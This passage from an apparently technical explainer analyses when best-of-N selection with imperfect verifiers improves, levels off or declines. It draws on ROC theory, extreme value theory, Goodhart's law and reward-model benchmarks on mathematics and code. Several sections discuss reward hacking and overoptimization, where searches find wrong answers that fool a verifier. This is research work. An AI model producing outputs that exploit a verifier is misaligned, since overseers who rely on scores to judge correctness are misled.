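To reach a slope of 891, a threshold that accepts 1% of correct answers can accept only about one in 89,000 wrong answers. AUROC is too coarse to show whether a verifier comes close to this.

The limit can also be irrelevant in practice. If the curve reaches its final slope only within the top 0.01% of candidates, that slope doesn't determine the result until N is well above 10,000. At N = 100, the result depends on the average slope over roughly the top 1%.

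### Why small N cannot predict large N

Dorner and colleagues prove that selected accuracy measured at small N, such as 1, 2, 5 and 10, cannot be extrapolated to larger N without further assumptions. For any verifier whose limit is below 1, and any n, two other verifiers match its selected accuracy as closely as desired at every N up to n, but one has a limit of 0 and the other has a limit of 1.

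Both verifiers can be built with small changes to the top of the ranking. The bad verifier places the highest-scoring fraction δ of wrong answers above every correct answer. This makes the slope of the ROC curve at the origin 0, so the limit is 0. The good verifier places those same wrong answers just below the correct answers they were mixed with. Some correct answers then outrank every wrong one, so the limit is 1. By the bound on small defects, neither change is noticeable up to n if δ is small enough.

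For example, let π = 0.5, and suppose the measurements go up to N = 100 and are accurate to one percentage point. Then δ can be 0.0002, or one wrong answer in 5,000. The harmful change lowers Verifier 1's accuracy from 100% to 99% at N = 100, to 37% at N = 10,000, and to practically zero at N = 100,000.

Does it help to assume that the ranking has no bad patch at the top? Only partly. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right, selected accuracy cannot fall as N grows, so the last measurement is a floor. But there is still no useful ceiling. Dorner and colleagues show that for concave curves made of straight pieces, selected accuracy has the form

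1 − (1 − π) · Σ wᵢ xᵢ^(N−1),

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and no xᵢ is greater than 1. Every term with xᵢ below 1 eventually vanishes, so any permanent shortfall comes from a term with xᵢ equal to 1. Replace that 1 with 0.99999, with a tiny adjustment elsewhere to keep the curve valid, and the results up to N = 100 barely move. The term now dies out, though, and the limit becomes 1.

These proofs show what could happen, but a real verifier's errors may be regular enough to allow some extrapolation. Dorner and colleagues leave open which assumptions would be sufficient. Gui and colleagues prove a similar result and conclude that, in practice, a rising curve should never be extended beyond the number of labelled candidates per problem. That seems right, since a pool of 100 candidates contains on average one from the top 1% and usually none from the top 0.1%.

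### Tests on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues checked their formula on a few GSM8K questions, mostly chosen because a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had answered them wrongly. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from models in the Qwen3 and Llama families. Models from the same families, sometimes including the generator itself, reasoned through each answer and graded it from 0 to 10. Some runs averaged five grades per answer. The researchers estimated π and the ROC curve from the scored answers, put them into the formula, and compared the prediction with the result of repeatedly drawing N of the 1,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The two agreed closely. In a case where the relative error was noticeable, the absolute error stayed below one percentage point.

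Close agreement is expected because the formula is exact and both sides of the comparison use the same 1,000 answers. The test is still useful for checking how the formula handles ties. The main proofs assume continuous scores, but a judge that grades from 0 to 10 gives many answers the same score. Drawing a straight line across each group of ties in the ROC curve is equivalent to breaking the ties at random, and with this correction the formula also works for coarse grades.

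On one question, several verifiers performed similarly up to N = 3 and then diverged. Their ROC curves were similar near the top right corner, where the threshold is loosest, but had different slopes near the origin.

The same thing happened on the full GSM8K test set, where Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B performed equally well as graders at small N but separated as N grew. By the N = 2 identity, equal accuracy at N = 2 means equal within-problem AUROC, averaged with weights π(1 − π). So AUROC measured on these problems would have given little reason to prefer either grader. Dorner and colleagues also tested both graders on MATH500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems, but describe this pattern only for GSM8K.

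## When does selected accuracy keep rising, level off or fall?

Going from N to N + 1 candidates changes selected accuracy by ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u), a sum of the rises and falls in the accuracy-by-rank curve Q with nonnegative weights. So if Q never falls, an extra candidate never lowers selected accuracy. The odds of being correct at each position are proportional to the slope of the ROC curve, so Q never falls if and only if the ROC curve is concave.

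Selected accuracy can therefore fall only if higher scores mean lower accuracy somewhere in the ranking. Dorner and colleagues conclude that overoptimization, where results get worse as selection gets stronger, can affect best-of-N on right-or-wrong answers only if the verifier's ROC curve is not concave.

A stretch where Q falls is necessary for selected accuracy to fall, but not sufficient. Suppose 40% of the candidates in the bottom half of the ranking are correct, along with 30% of those in the next tenth and all of those above that. Q drops by 0.1 at u = 0.5 and rises by 0.7 at u = 0.6. The rise outweighs the drop at every N, so selected accuracy never falls.

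### How the shape of the ranking carries over

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call shape transfer. As N grows, selected accuracy changes direction no more times than Q does on the way up the ranking. If both change direction the same number of times, their rises and falls come in the same order.

The proof adapts Descartes' rule of signs, by which a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as sign changes in its coefficients. Each rise or fall in Q at position u contributes a term proportional to u^N to the value of the next candidate. As N grows, the terms from low in the ranking shrink fastest, so the terms from higher up increasingly determine the total. The total can't change sign more often as N grows than the terms do from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

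If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, selected accuracy also has a single peak, which comes at a finite N if Q is still falling at the top of the ranking. Dividing every term by the value of u^N at Q's peak shows why. The scaled gains from below Q's peak shrink with each new candidate while the scaled losses from above it grow, so once an extra candidate stops helping, no later one will help. For example, Verifier 3's selected accuracy rises up to N = 6 and falls from then on.

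The theorem also applies to averages over problems, but the average of single-peaked curves may have more than one peak. Suppose that on half the problems, the bottom 40% of candidates are wrong, the next 40% are correct and the top 20% are wrong. On the other half, only the top 1% of candidates are correct.

| N | 1 | 2 | 15 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of problems | 40% | 48% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
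| Second half | 1% | 2% | 14% | 63% | 100% |
| All problems | 20.5% | 25% | 9% | 32% | 50% |

Someone who stopped at the first fall would settle for N = 2 and 25%. (They would also be right to on half of the problems.)

### A contest between two maxima

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) offers an explanation for why a ranking might get worse towards the top. It treats best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one, and selection succeeds if the correct answer scores higher. If π is the proportion of correct answers, about πN of the N candidates are correct and (1 − π)N are wrong. For large N, the result depends on how fast the maximum score in each group grows with N, and typical scores hardly matter.

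Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Its main theorem resembles the central limit theorem, by which averages of many draws tend towards a bell curve almost regardless of what is being averaged. If the maximum of a growing sample settles into a stable shape at all, after suitable shifting and rescaling, there are only three types of shape:

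- The Gumbel type arises when high scores become rare at an exponential rate or faster, as with the Gaussian bell curve.
- The Fréchet type arises from heavy tails, where very high scores are rare but not vanishingly so. The Pareto distribution, often used for large incomes, is an example.
- The Weibull type arises in many cases where scores have a hard upper limit, such as a verifier that outputs a probability.

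Yano and colleagues use these shapes to compare the two maxima. If the correct maximum exceeds the wrong one by a margin that keeps growing relative to the random fluctuations in both, selected accuracy approaches 1. If the wrong maximum exceeds the correct one in this way, accuracy approaches 0. Otherwise, accuracy approaches a value in between.

That gives the end of the curve. The start depends on AUROC, since the second candidate helps if AUROC is above 0.5 and hurts if it is below. Leaving out the in-between case, there are four patterns:

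| AUROC | Maximum that pulls ahead | Limit | Typical curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Correct | 1 | Rises throughout |
| Below 0.5 | Correct | 1 | Falls, then rises |
| Above 0.5 | Wrong | 0 | Rises, then falls |
| Below 0.5 | Wrong | 0 | Falls throughout |

The third pattern is the dangerous one, because a small test makes the verifier look good. Yano and colleagues call it reward hacking.

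### Two Gaussians

Suppose that the scores of correct answers follow a Gaussian distribution, and so do the scores of wrong answers. The largest of n draws from a Gaussian with mean μ and spread (standard deviation) σ is roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln n).

As the number of answers grows, each group's mean score stays fixed, but its spread is multiplied by a factor that grows slowly. The group with the larger spread will eventually have the higher maximum, however far its mean is below the other group's. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread.

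If the scores are Gaussian with different spreads, the four typical curves are the only ones possible. The log-odds that an answer is correct are then a quadratic function of its score, so Q changes direction at most once. By shape transfer, selected accuracy also changes direction at most once.

Setting the two maxima equal gives the N at which the wrong one catches up:

crossover = exp( gap² / (2 · (difference in spread)²) ),

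where the gap is the difference between the means. Let the gap be 1 and the spread of correct scores be 1, and vary the spread of the wrong scores. The last three columns below come from evaluating the rank formula numerically with π = 0.5.

| Spread of wrong scores | AUROC | Crossover | Best N | Accuracy at best N | Accuracy at N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.76 | none | no limit | approaches 100% | 98% |
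| 1.2 | 0.74 | about 268,000 | about 95 | 78% | 72% |
| 1.3 | 0.73 | 259 | 15 | 71% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 7 | 5 | 65% | 6% |

From the first row to the last, AUROC falls by only 0.05, but accuracy at N = 10,000 falls by 92 points. Two of the verifiers differ by 0.02 in AUROC, which few people would treat as a reason to choose one over the other, but selected accuracy keeps rising with one and starts to fall at around 95 candidates with the other.

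The crossover is a poor estimate of the best N unless it is small. Yano and colleagues describe it as a leading-order scale, not the exact optimum, although it matched the best N well in their simulations. In the second row, the crossover is almost 3,000 times the best N, and accuracy at the crossover has dropped to 62%.

The first reason is that accuracy starts to fall long before the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one. In the second row, the chance that an answer is correct peaks at a score of about 3.3, but the two maxima only meet at about 6. Between those scores, an answer is still more likely to be right than wrong, but less so as its score rises. The second reason is that √(2 ln n) is only accurate for enormous n. For 100 draws it gives 3.03, while the average maximum of 100 standard Gaussian draws is 2.51.

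The crossover is sensitive to the difference in spread. Halving that difference raises the crossover to its fourth power. With a spread of 1.01 instead of 1.2, the formula gives a crossover of e^5000, so the eventual collapse does not matter in practice.

Even in the favourable cases, selected accuracy rises slowly with N when the verifier is imperfect. With a perfect verifier, the chance of failure is (1 − π)^N, which at π = 0.5 is below one in a thousand by N = 10. When the scores of correct and incorrect answers both have a spread of 1, the chance of failure is 6% at N = 100 and 1.6% at N = 10,000. Yano and colleagues show that when correct answers have the larger spread, failures decline roughly as a power of N instead of exponentially.

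### Errors that are the same for right and wrong answers

Another way to model a verifier is to treat its score as the truth (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one) plus a random error that is independent of the truth. Correct answers then have the same score distribution as wrong ones, shifted up by 1.

A candidate with score s is either a correct answer with an error of s − 1 or a wrong answer with an error of s. The second explanation needs a larger error. How much the score favours correctness depends on how much rarer the larger error is:

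odds of being correct = base odds × (density of errors at s − 1) / (density of errors at s).

Gui and colleagues use this ratio to sort error distributions into three classes. Take a Gaussian with spread 1, a Laplace distribution with scale 1 (a sharp peak with exponential tails on both sides), and Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve but has heavy tails. The base odds are multiplied by:

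| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 13,360 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | about 10^43 | 2.7 | 1.04 |

With Gaussian errors, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 9 that a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to a correct answer. With Laplace errors, each extra unit makes an error rarer by the same factor, e, so a score of 100 is no better evidence of correctness than a score of 2. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is nearly as common as an error of 99, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of correctness.

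For π = 0.5, the resulting selected accuracies are:

| Errors | N = 11 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 84% | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 73% | 66% | 54% | 50% |

As the number of candidates grows, selected accuracy keeps rising with Gaussian errors, levels off with Laplace errors and returns to base accuracy with heavy-tailed errors. The in-between case, where accuracy levels off, occurs for every verifier whose scores have equally steep exponential tails for correct and wrong answers. It is therefore less unusual than Yano and colleagues suggest. They expect it to be very rare because, with Gaussian scores, it requires correct and wrong answers to have identical score distributions.

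Accuracy is guaranteed never to fall at any N if and only if the error distribution is log-concave, meaning the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. Gaussian and Laplace distributions meet this condition. For any error distribution that does not, Gui and colleagues show that Q must fall somewhere for some pair of quality levels.

They checked the three classes by simulating verifiers for N up to 512, with true quality spread evenly over a range and six levels of correlation between score and quality. With Gaussian errors, average quality, the measure of accuracy here, kept rising up to N = 512 at all six levels. Laplace errors never produced a statistically supported downturn. Student's t errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom produced a downturn at every correlation level. A higher correlation delayed the downturn and made it milder, but did not remove it.

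### Why Gaussian scores can still produce a downturn

Gaussian errors never cause a downturn in the second model, but Gaussian scores caused downturns in three rows of the earlier table. The results differ because the second model assumes independent errors. If the error has the same distribution for right and wrong answers, the two spreads are equal, as in the first row of that table. The other rows require a verifier whose errors are larger on wrong answers.

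Gui and colleagues sum this up as "scale beats shift". In the logarithm of a Gaussian density, the spread determines the coefficient of the squared score, while the mean affects only the coefficient of the score itself, so the spread matters more at high enough scores. More generally, an extreme score is evidence for the group with the heavier tail. If the tails have the same form, it is evidence for the group with the larger spread, and if the spreads are also equal, for the group with the higher mean.

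They also simulated this case. Average quality kept rising up to N = 512 at all six correlation levels when errors were larger on better answers. When errors were larger on worse answers, it eventually fell at four of the six levels, and in the worst case best-of-N ended up worse than random selection. One of the failing verifiers had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

Wrong answers might have the larger spread of scores because they range from gibberish to a nearly complete proof with one bad step, while correct solutions to a mathematics problem have a lot in common. Five of the six reward models that Yano and colleagues measured gave wrong answers the larger spread on all three datasets.

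### Goodhart's law

This analysis grew out of earlier work on Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a 2023 forum post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa studied choosing outcomes by a proxy equal to true value plus independent error. They asked what happens to the true value as the minimum proxy score for acceptance rises. Raising that minimum has much the same effect as raising N.

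They explain that a very high total can come from high value or from large error. If both parts are Gaussian, it most likely comes from some of each. If the error has heavy tails and the value does not, it most likely comes from an enormous error and an ordinary value. Average value may rise at first, but under strong selection it returns to where it would have been with no selection. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

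Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove both halves of the result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. As selection gets stronger, heavy-tailed independent error brings the average value back to its starting point, provided the value's tail is sufficiently lighter. Error with tails lighter than exponential lets the average value grow without limit, if the value itself has no upper limit. Correctness does have an upper limit, so in best-of-N, accuracy approaches 1 instead. Laplace errors are on the border between the two cases.

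They mainly study training, where developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They show that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can obtain an arbitrarily high proxy reward despite this penalty, while staying arbitrarily close to the original and being no more useful than it.

When a verifier's error is independent of whether the answer is correct, selection can't do worse than random, a result the 2023 post sets as an exercise. In best-of-N, being correct raises an answer's score whatever error it receives, so it can only improve the answer's chance of being chosen. Therefore, if selected accuracy falls below base accuracy, as it does for Verifiers 2 and 3 at N = 100, the verifier's errors must depend on whether the answer is correct.

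Without independence, light tails no longer ensure that stronger selection keeps raising the true value, even if the proxy is right on average. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a standard Gaussian. The proxy is exact for outcomes more than one unit from the average, and has a Gaussian error with a spread of 2 for the mediocre outcomes in between. The error averages zero at every level of true value. But a proxy score of 8 is far more likely to come from a mediocre outcome with a large error than from a true value of 8, so under strong selection the average value approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but even among the mediocre outcomes a high proxy score favours the better ones.)

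A review published with *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls the assumption of independent errors implausible, because a proxy usually fails by breaking down in unfamiliar situations, not by adding noise everywhere. In the comments, the authors explain that they wanted to show bad outcomes were possible even with independent errors, since others had already covered proxies that conflict with the goal.

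Their later evidence supports the reviewer. The two reward models they tested mostly appeared to have light-tailed scores, which would rule out overoptimization if errors were also independent of true quality. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) had observed overoptimization in similar models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true quality. For best-of-N, this makes the size of a verifier's errors on wrong answers a more plausible cause than heavy tails themselves.

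### How far the assumptions hold

Whether scores are heavy-tailed depends on the scale as well as the verifier. Replacing every score s with e^s turns Gaussian scores into log-normal ones, which are heavy-tailed, but best-of-N still returns the same answers. The three error classes therefore apply only on a scale where the score is truth plus independent error, and such a scale may not exist. Comparing the tail for correct answers with the tail for wrong ones avoids this problem, because any strictly increasing rescaling leaves their ratio unchanged. The ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve. As Yano and colleagues point out, selected accuracy can keep rising with heavy-tailed scores if the correct answers have the heavier tail.

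The formulas also assume that the candidates are independent draws from the same generator. This holds for ordinary repeated sampling but not for systems that revise earlier attempts, like the olympiad system of Moshkov and colleagues, because a flaw the verifier missed in one round can carry over into the next.

Extreme value theory also needs continuous scores. If a judge grades from 0 to 10, the maximum can't exceed 10. If 5% of candidates get a 10, the chance that at least one of 100 candidates does is 99.4%, so with 100 or more candidates, best-of-N almost always picks at random among the tens. Selected accuracy then levels off at the share of tens that are correct, regardless of how lower scores are distributed. Shape transfer still holds if Q is averaged over ties, so accuracy can fall on the way to that level if nines are correct more often than tens.

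On each problem, the verifier picks a correct answer if the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores every wrong one. If this becomes nearly certain on 80% of problems as candidates are added, and nearly impossible on the other 20%, average accuracy levels off near 80%, even though accuracy on each individual problem approaches 100% or 0%.

The limits may only appear at values of N too large to use in practice. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, quality was still rising at N = 512 when the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, though in theory it must eventually return to its starting point. They also prove that mixing a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors into Gaussian ones changes the limit from perfect accuracy to base accuracy. However, the bound on corrupted scores keeps the effect negligible while N is far below one divided by that share.

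## How often has selected accuracy been seen to fall as N grows?

Published measurements don't support a single threshold beyond which selected accuracy falls. In most of them, accuracy flattens out as N grows without clearly falling, and the clearest falls occurred with particular combinations of verifier, task and generator. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless gives a general range, stating that reward-model errors dominate beyond about 64 to 256 candidates and that accuracy then levels off or falls.

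### Results from 2021 to 2025

Cobbe and colleagues saw the earliest of these falls in 2021, when they used a 6-billion-parameter verifier on GSM8K and selected accuracy dropped beyond 400 solutions per problem. They suggest that a wide enough search eventually finds solutions that fool the verifier.

This verifier's training set had only 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems. At N = 400 the winner usually comes from the top 0.25% of the ranking, and a set of 100 solutions includes one that high for roughly one problem in four. Across all the problems, that still gave the verifier nearly 2,000 such solutions to learn from. But the training solutions were random samples from the generator, drawn before the verifier existed. Few of them would have been wrong solutions that the finished verifier overrates, which are the ones a search over 400 or more solutions picks out.

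Three years later, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) extended the range to N = 10,000. Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters generated solutions to 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a collection of competition problems. A reward model called ArmoRM scored the solutions. Accuracy from picking the highest-scoring solution rose at first and levelled off at around 100 solutions, as did accuracy from two methods based on voting. For the smaller generator on MATH, pass@N rose from 82.9% at N = 100 to 98.4% at N = 10,000. Over the same range, the best of the three selection methods improved from 40.5% to 41.4%, about one extra problem out of 128.

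Accuracy levelled off here rather than falling, but more than half the problems went unsolved even though a correct answer was almost always available. The correct answers were mostly not lucky guesses, so a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to detect. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct GSM8K solutions and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, including most of those for problems the generator rarely solved.

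Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied a related method that uses the verifier before the solutions are finished. The generator writes several versions of the next step, the verifier scores the partial solutions, and only the highest-scoring ones continue. The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, with up to 32 finished solutions per problem. With one solution per problem, search with a process reward model beat ordinary sampling on GSM8K by more than 20 points. With 16 solutions, search was behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH.

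The deficit was larger on harder problems. With DeepSeekMath as the generator and a verifier trained on final answers, search at 32 solutions trailed by 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 24 points on the hardest. When the researchers left the hardest level out of the training data, search trailed by 33 points on that level.

Yu and colleagues measured pass@N, which assumes a perfect choice among the finished solutions. Their result therefore doesn't show that best-of-N gets worse with N, although people sometimes read it that way. A bad verifier can hurt search at every step, but it can't affect pass@N for ordinary sampling. Pass@N under search also kept improving as the number of finished solutions grew, but more slowly than under ordinary sampling.

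In one test closer to best-of-N, they had the verifier choose from up to 256 versions of the opening step alone, and checked whether any of the chosen versions could still lead to a correct answer. As the number of versions grew, more problems had a usable opening among them, but the verifier's success rate improved only slightly, levelled off or, in some settings, fell. In 77% to 89% of the problems left unsolved after a full search, an outcome-trained verifier had at some step discarded every partial solution that could have worked.

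### Six reward models on 10,000 candidates

Yano and colleagues reused the candidates that Brown and colleagues had stored, 10,000 for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs across GSM8K, MATH, formal proofs and programming contests. They scored every candidate with six reward models near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, then estimated selected accuracy at each N by drawing candidates from the pool 1,000 times.

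They plot average accuracy for one of the six, RAMO, and give exact figures for four others. In each case they cover all pairs and a subset with "reward hacking" (a rise followed by a fall). The exact figures include these:

| Reward model | All pairs, N = 32 | All pairs, N = 8,192 | Subset, N = 32 | Subset, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
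| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| AllenAI RB2, Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Over all pairs, accuracy rose at every one of the eight doublings from 32 to 8,192, for all four reward models in the table. The gains were small, between 0.35 and 0.75 points per doubling on average. Still, ArmoRM's accuracy had stopped rising at around 100 candidates drawn from the same collection, so that plateau may have had more to do with the verifier than with best-of-N. (The comparison is loose, because the new averages include more tasks and weaker generators, for which correct answers only start to appear at large N.)

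An average over all pairs can hide drops in accuracy on individual tasks. Yano and colleagues also plot accuracy for three combinations of a mathematics task and a generator. They report that accuracy in these plots often improved slowly, levelled off or fell, and that some curves changed direction.

The subset looks alarming, but much of its fall could come from the way it was put together. The paper doesn't define the subset. Suppose it consists of problems where the highest-scoring of the 10,000 stored candidates is wrong. If each draw takes N different candidates, it includes that top candidate with probability N/10,000 and then fails. Suppose also that accuracy is 16.6% whenever the draw misses it, regardless of N. For the smallest Skywork model, this gives almost the reported curve:

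| N | 256 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy on the subset | 16.3% | 15.1% | 13.3% | 10.3% | 3.7% |
| 16.6% × (1 − N/10,000) | 16.2% | 14.9% | 13.2% | 9.8% | 3.0% |

With suitable constants, the curves of the 8B Skywork model and the AllenAI model also come close. The 4B model's does not.

A subset like this would show a fall even if more sampling did no harm. If a verifier's accuracy settles at 50% on every problem, the top candidate will be wrong in about half of the stored pools. Accuracy on those problems will drop towards zero as N approaches 10,000, while accuracy on the others climbs towards 100%. With fresh candidates, both groups would stay at 50%. Some problems in the subset may have a real downturn, but this curve can't show how many.

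### Means and spreads

With Gaussian scores, selected accuracy can rise and then fall as N grows only if correct answers have a higher mean score and wrong answers have a larger spread. Yano and colleagues found this combination in 71% of the problem instances they checked. The figures below are for MATH solutions from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The last column gives the result of the Gaussian crossover formula, which is approximate because the published means and variances are rounded.

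| Reward model | Mean score, correct / wrong | Spread, correct / wrong | Gaussian crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO, Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 / −3.2 | 1.4 / 2.1 | about 4 |
| AllenAI RB2, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.1 / −1.0 | 0.9 / 1.3 | about 13 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 6.1 / 3.4 | 1.9 / 2.8 | about 70 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 8.3 / 4.7 | 2.7 / 3.5 | thousands or more |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 18 / 11 | 7.3 / 8.6 | over 10,000 |
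| Skywork V2, Qwen3 4B | 17 / 11 | 5.9 / 4.7 | none |

On GSM8K the imbalance was generally greater. The spread was 13% to 87% larger for wrong answers under all six reward models. On MATH solutions from Pythia-12B, a much weaker generator, the two spreads were within 7% of each other under every reward model except RAMO, where the spread was 37% larger for wrong answers.

The formula correctly singles out RAMO, the reward model for which Yano and colleagues report that reward hacking occurs particularly often. RAMO has the lowest crossover on the MATH solutions from both generators. But the N that the formula predicts is far too low. It puts the AllenAI model's crossover at about 13 on MATH and 18 on GSM8K, yet that model's average accuracy over all pairs was still rising at N = 8,192.

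One likely reason is that the spread of wrong answers' scores depends on both ends of the distribution, while best-of-N uses only the upper end. All six reward models gave wrong answers a longer tail of low scores than of high ones on GSM8K, and four of the six did on MATH solutions from Llama 3. A few solutions with very low scores widen the spread but are never selected.

Goodness-of-fit tests on the Pythia-12B solutions are also evidence against the Gaussian assumption. For the 8B Skywork model built on Qwen3, the wrong answers' scores were compatible with a Gaussian on only 9% of problems and with a skewed Gaussian on 41%. The 71% is therefore better read as the share of problems that meet a warning condition than as the share where accuracy falls.

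### Mathematics with up to 256 candidates

Gui and colleagues used smaller pools but a stricter test. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. Four reward models scored the answers: three from the Skywork V2 series and the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 reward model. The researchers calculated the expected accuracy at every N up to 256.

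Picking the highest point of a noisy curve and measuring the drop from there exaggerates the drop. Their confidence intervals allow for this, and they call a fall a downturn only if the whole 95% interval is above zero. With the normal input, a question followed by an answer, none of the eight curves passed:

| Reward model | MATH-500: best N | Fall by N = 256, in points | GSM8K: best N | Fall by N = 256, in points |
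|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1B | 24 | 0.5 (−1.8 to 2.8) | 12 | 0.7 (−0.3 to 1.7) |
| Skywork 3B | 160 | 0.1 (−0.9 to 1.2) | 12 | 0.5 (−0.4 to 1.4) |
| Skywork 4B | 256 | none | 24 | 0.3 (−0.4 to 1.0) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) | 16 | 0.3 (−0.6 to 1.3) |

Even in these null results, accuracy peaked before N = 256 on seven of the eight curves, and on GSM8K the best N was never above 24. The data rule out large falls, but not a fall of a point or two. At N = 256 the draw includes the whole pool, so the result depends on one selected answer per problem, and even with 500 problems the margin of error is a few points.

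*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the same 500 problems to test process reward models on six generators, with N from 8 to 128. It reports accuracy averaged over the five values of N, with 74.4% for its own method and 74.1% for an established reward model. These averages don't show whether accuracy fell as N grew, because a verifier that improves from 70% to 78% could have the same average as one that declines from 78% to 70%.

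### Removing the question

Gui and colleagues then repeated the scoring without the question. Three of the four reward models still showed no supported downturn on either MATH-500 or GSM8K. The fourth, Tulu 3, showed one only on MATH-500, where its accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at N = 256 (interval 3.2 to 8.8). The interval is far enough from zero that testing 16 conditions doesn't explain the drop.

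Two further tests suggest that a verifier does not need the question. In one, the researchers replaced the question with a fixed placeholder, and in the other they paired each answer with the question from a different problem.

| Input to Tulu 3 | Within-problem AUROC | Accuracy of top 1% compared with average | Best N | Fall by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.74 | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points |
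| Answer only | 0.58 | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Placeholder and answer | 0.70 | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points |
| Wrong question and answer | 0.61 | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 points |

The placeholder gave Tulu 3 no more information about the question than the answer-only test did, but the large fall disappeared. Reward models are designed to score an assistant's reply to a user. In the answer-only test, the solution was entered as the user's message, so there was no reply to score. This unusual format explains at least part of the fall, so the result is better evidence of how a verifier handles unfamiliar input than of how best-of-N performs in normal use.

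Removing the question made little difference to the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model. Its AUROC was 0.81 with the question and 0.80 without it, and accuracy was highest at N = 256 in both cases. A written solution usually repeats enough of the problem for a reader to check the working. When the model was given the wrong question, its AUROC dropped to 0.64 and accuracy peaked at N = 8, although the 2.3-point fall after that was not statistically supported.

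### Failures in code

For a wider survey, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public benchmark from 2024 that contains 32 responses to each prompt from four language models. They evaluated 13 reward models on each of five tasks, giving 65 pairs of a reward model and a task. The tasks were MATH, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), following instructions (IFEval) and short Python programs (MBPP+).

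In six of the 65 pairs, the four highest-scoring responses were correct less often than the average response. All six were on MBPP+.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Within-problem AUROC | Accuracy of top 4 of 32 compared with average | Best N | Fall by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 0.54 | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 0.46 | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points |
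| Nemotron 340B | 0.48 | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.45 | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling 7B | 0.39 | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points |

The bottom four verifiers never helped. They ranked a wrong program above a correct one more often than not, so adding even a second candidate lowered accuracy. They were harmful, but they did not show the deceptive pattern in which accuracy improves in a small test and then falls at large N. Only Eurus and Skywork improved accuracy before lowering it. Eurus's improvement ended at N = 2, and only its fall was statistically supported, with an interval of 1.8 to 10.0 points.

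With 65 pairs, one supported fall could be a coincidence. Gui and colleagues therefore used half of the problems to choose a maximum N and the other half to test whether that limit improved selected accuracy, correcting for the number of tests. It did for four of the six: Eurus, Starling, Nemotron and the larger InternLM2 model. So there is good evidence in about 6% of the pairs that using all 32 candidates was worse than stopping earlier.

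The failures are concentrated in code, but this pattern depends partly on how many responses count as "the top". If it means the best two responses instead of the best four, one pair on GPQA also has a bad top. If it means the best eight, Eurus no longer has one. All six failures also come from the same responses to a single set of about 500 programming problems, so they are weaker evidence than six independent failures would be.

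How far accuracy falls depends on the generator as well as the reward model. When Eurus scored programs by Llama 3 8B, its top four were correct 13.0 points more often than average, and accuracy fell 1.1 points from its peak. When it scored programs by Claude 3 Haiku, its top four were correct 12.7 points less often than average, and accuracy fell 17.8 points. The other five reward models also ranked well at the top with some generators and badly with others. A verifier that does well on one model's programs may therefore fail on another's, even for the same problems.

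### What the high-scoring wrong answers look like

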